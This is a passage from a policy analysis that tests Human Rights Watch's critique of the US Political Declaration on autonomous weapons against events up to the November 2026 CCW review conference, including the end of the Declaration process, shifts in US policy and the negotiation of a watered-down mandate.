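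Willing governments could finish a treaty outside the CCW in 15 months, even for weapons that rely on software. Getting the leading developers of autonomous weapons to join would be harder. HRW points out that more than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of those that had produced or used them, took part in the Oslo talks. If the leading developers of autonomous weapons stayed away, a treaty would depend much more on its influence over states that hadn't joined, and the recent record on mines and cluster munitions suggests that such influence weakens when governments feel threatened.

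### Testing the predictions about delay and investment

The best reply to Wareham's claim about delay is that a government with a veto can block a treaty without using voluntary commitments as an excuse. Russia opposed any new rules, voluntary or not, and in March 2022 it held up two of the GGE's five days of talks by refusing to adopt the agenda. The United States was blocking a treaty well before it proposed the Declaration. It still favoured voluntary norms at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That preference fits HRW's view that voluntary measures serve as a substitute for law, but it does not show that the Declaration caused any delay, because the US position had not changed.

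Governments that are hesitant about a treaty are a better test of HRW's prediction. A US ally might find it awkward to oppose a treaty without offering an alternative, and the Declaration would give it one. The prediction would gain support if states that had favoured negotiations lost interest after endorsing the Declaration, or if diplomats cited the Declaration to argue that new law was unnecessary. The prediction would lose support if endorsing states kept pressing for a treaty as hard as before, or if negotiators used the Declaration's text in a binding draft.

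The prediction about investment is harder to test. HRW did not explain how the Declaration would encourage investment, but one plausible explanation is that defence ministries and manufacturers hold back from weapons that governments could soon ban, and the Declaration might reassure them that such weapons will remain acceptable if they follow certain procedures. But the war in Ukraine and competition between the major powers may already give them enough reason to invest. Stop Killer Robots was already calling the United States "one of the main investors in autonomous warfare" when the Declaration came out. The Declaration's testing and oversight measures could even slow some projects.

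A rise in spending since 2023 would therefore prove little. Better evidence for HRW's claim would be budget papers or company filings that cite the Declaration as a reason to go ahead, or spending that grew faster in endorsing states than in non-endorsing states with similar threats and budgets. If spending grew equally in both groups, or if endorsing states cancelled weapons that failed the tests the Declaration calls for, that would count against the claim. Wareham offered no figures in March 2023, less than three weeks after the launch, when she could hardly have had any.

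## What happened to the Declaration and the treaty talks

HRW's critique implies that the Declaration would do little to restrain the states behind it, that voluntary measures like it would take the place of a treaty, and that the CCW could not produce one. HRW did not say when it expected these outcomes, but there is evidence on each from events since 2023.

### The end of the Declaration process

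Support for the Declaration grew quickly, from 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month and 54 by March 2024. That March the endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up three working groups, one of which Austria chaired. This went a little beyond the commitment in the text to continue discussions.

The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Ending the meetings did not withdraw the US from the declaration, and it is unclear whether Washington still stands by the text. This uncertainty is a weakness of political declarations. A government has to give notice to leave a treaty, so other members know where it stands, but it can drop a political declaration simply by no longer mentioning it.

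The new administration also turned against other non-binding efforts. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. The resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to Just Security, US diplomats objected that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters".

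The United States helped found the REAIM summits, but in February 2026 it refused to sign the declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed. The 2023 call to action had 57 backers and the 2024 text from Seoul had more than 60, so support for voluntary commitments also fell among many other states.

### US policy in 2026

The Pentagon published a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Just Security notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and restricts AI only to "any lawful use".

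The strategy soon led to a dispute with one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then signed a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

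HRW responded in March with *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), which called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was "unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards" on weapons development. It also urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen what it called the draft treaty. The dispatch does not mention the Declaration.

The Pentagon's decision did not breach the Declaration either, because the Declaration does not rule out fully autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore better evidence for HRW's complaint about the Declaration's content than for its complaint about legal form. Anthropic's contract terms set a firmer limit on autonomous weapons than 54 governments had agreed to in the Declaration, but that limit ended when the Pentagon found another supplier.

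HRW also wrote that the January strategy "apparently" removed the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. HRW was right to hedge, because the requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, and a strategy that omits it does not necessarily repeal it. But the Pentagon has also ordered a revision of the Directive, so the requirement is no longer secure. In 2023 HRW had criticised the requirement's wording as too vague to mean much, but its alarm at the apparent removal suggests that it saw some value in even a loose standard.

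Reports on the speed of US targeting are harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, claims that US forces hit over 1,000 Iranian targets within a day of the war's start. It also cites investigative media reports that the US military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. The Declaration does not limit the pace of targeting. At 1,000 decisions an hour, ten officers would have 36 seconds for each target and a hundred would have six minutes, so the quality of human review would depend heavily on staffing.

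None of this proves that US forces have stopped testing weapons, training operators or reviewing new systems for legality. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because each endorsing state decides what to publish. But the Declaration did not prevent a new administration from changing course, and there is little sign that it made the change harder.

A treaty would have changed little of this directly if the United States had not joined it. The Pentagon could still have rejected Anthropic's limits, and "any lawful use" would have covered the same weapons. If the United States had joined, the phrase would have excluded whatever the treaty prohibited, at least until Washington withdrew.

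An outside treaty could have had some effect through allies. The landmine and cluster munition treaties forbid members to help anyone do what they ban, and a similar clause might have stopped members from supplying parts for prohibited weapons. Members might still have been able to fight alongside states that had not joined, as the cluster munition treaty allows. Stigma, HRW's other route to influence, looks weak against the current administration, whose National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

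### Endorsing states and the push for a treaty

If the Declaration had displaced a treaty, endorsing states should have lost interest in negotiating one. Votes in the UN General Assembly are a poor test of whether they did.

Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states voted for it in the Assembly's disarmament committee. According to Stop Killer Robots, 161 states supported the following year's resolution and 156 supported the one in 2025. The UN has 193 members, so a fair number of the states that endorsed the Declaration must have voted for each resolution. But a government could vote for all three without wanting a treaty, because they called for very little. The 2023 resolution requested a report on governments' views, and the next two called for two days of consultations in New York and for the GGE to finish its work.

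States' statements about negotiations are more revealing, and Austria is the clearest case because it was committed to both efforts. After introducing the 2023 resolution, it chaired one of the Declaration's working groups. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that in May 2025, at the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, which 96 countries attended, Austria was among those warning that nobody might be legally responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. In November 2026, it and six other states proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, so chairing the working group evidently did not weaken its support for one.

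Belgium and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Declaration, were among the seven. On 22 October 2026, Ireland led a group of 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the group's plan for experts to negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and report a draft protocol to that year's annual CCW meeting. France, Germany and Italy, all endorsing states, supported the plan.

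However, the position of France and Germany is uncertain. A month later, The Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have backed down during the conference, or they may have wanted negotiations without promising to accept a binding result.

Britain, Japan and South Korea joined the United States in proposing voluntary principles to the GGE in 2022, before the Declaration existed, so their endorsement of it and their opposition to new law are not clear evidence of displacement. The leading opponents have not changed much either. In September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work towards a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune (2026). HRW had named the same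 four in 2021.

Support for a treaty grew while the Declaration was in place. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, recorded 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025. HRW counted 76 in favour of negotiations a year later. By the middle of the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The counts do not all measure the same thing, since a state can support a binding instrument in principle without being ready to negotiate on a particular text. Even so, an increase this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary commitments were reducing support.

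Opponents of a treaty also had an argument that did not depend on the Declaration. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia, the United States and others considered existing law sufficient. The Declaration process had ended about a year earlier, so states were unlikely to be using it as an excuse for inaction. The evidence so far is against HRW's prediction, though it might have proved more accurate if Washington had kept promoting the Declaration.

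### The GGE's text

HRW had doubted the CCW long before the Declaration. When the treaty's 2021 review conference failed to start negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for thwarting the majority. In November 2022 HRW set out alternative routes to a treaty, as Common Dreams (2022) reported, and in March 2023 Mary Wareham urged the GGE's members to take the issue to another forum. By August 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) favoured the General Assembly as that forum, partly because states could discuss ethics, human rights and proliferation there as well as the law of war.

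Yet in 2026 HRW put considerable effort into the CCW. In January it described the GGE's draft as a good basis for negotiations, though "not an end in itself". On 1 September Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", and then to agree in November to start negotiating. She still wanted references to human rights law and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but HRW was willing to leave those for the negotiations.

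This was a reasonable gamble. Rejecting the draft would have wasted years of work and given opponents an easy excuse, and supporters could have taken an agreed text to another forum. But backing the draft meant endorsing a text without HRW's own clearest prohibition, in a body where any opponent could later block its addition.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to a UN transcript, its chair said the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on the task over three years. The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so HRW overstated the text's status when it called it a "draft treaty" in March.

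The agreement was still an achievement, since the group had once been unable to agree on what it was discussing. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's 128 member states had accepted a text that defines autonomous weapons. But they had to weaken the report to reach agreement. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to dilute it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the result as "significantly watered down", but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

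### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what would follow. Four days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. A majority preferred to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

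Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes, draft by draft, what happened to the majority's proposal after that. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and is not neutral, but the changes in wording he cites are specific.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
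| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
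| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The final mandate gives states two years, until 2028, to draw up an instrument by consensus, and leaves open whether it will be legally binding.

Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the US delegates sought a consensus. The American delegation may well have behaved better during the talks, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), citing Swissinfo, reports that it also opposed a mandate for a treaty. If Russia had given way, the United States might have had to use its own veto.

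The night's concessions give some support to Wareham's general complaint about voluntary measures. States that did not want new law could argue for a non-binding agreement instead, and the compromise texts moved steadily towards their position. But a non-binding option did not satisfy Russia, which reportedly still rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even though the 2:00 draft no longer promised a treaty. Løvold reports that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. Because the conference decided by consensus, Russia's refusal was enough to block them.

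Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots regretted a "watered-down mandate", according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In the statement that KSL reported, the Red Cross repeated that humans must keep control over the use of force and stressed how unpredictable autonomous weapons can be, but did not condemn the outcome.

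Docherty, speaking for HRW, told The Guardian that autonomous weapons need binding law and that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed the five years the United States had proposed. The cluster munition talks did take 15 months, but Russia had no veto over them.

HRW's doubts about the CCW have held up well so far. The new mandate could still produce a protocol by 2028, but only if Russia and the United States both accept one. Just Security had predicted that a mandate short of full negotiations would bring loud calls to move to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty and countries outside the CCW can take part. On the conference's last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-members.

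Supporters of a treaty were free to leave the CCW talks and negotiate elsewhere. Norway's campaign against cluster munitions began with 46 states in Oslo, fewer than half of the 98 that supported a binding instrument in Geneva. But many of them valued an agreement that included the military powers, even a weak one. Brazil had co-sponsored the proposal for a treaty within a year, yet The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". This reluctance to leave the CCW has probably delayed a treaty more than the Declaration has.
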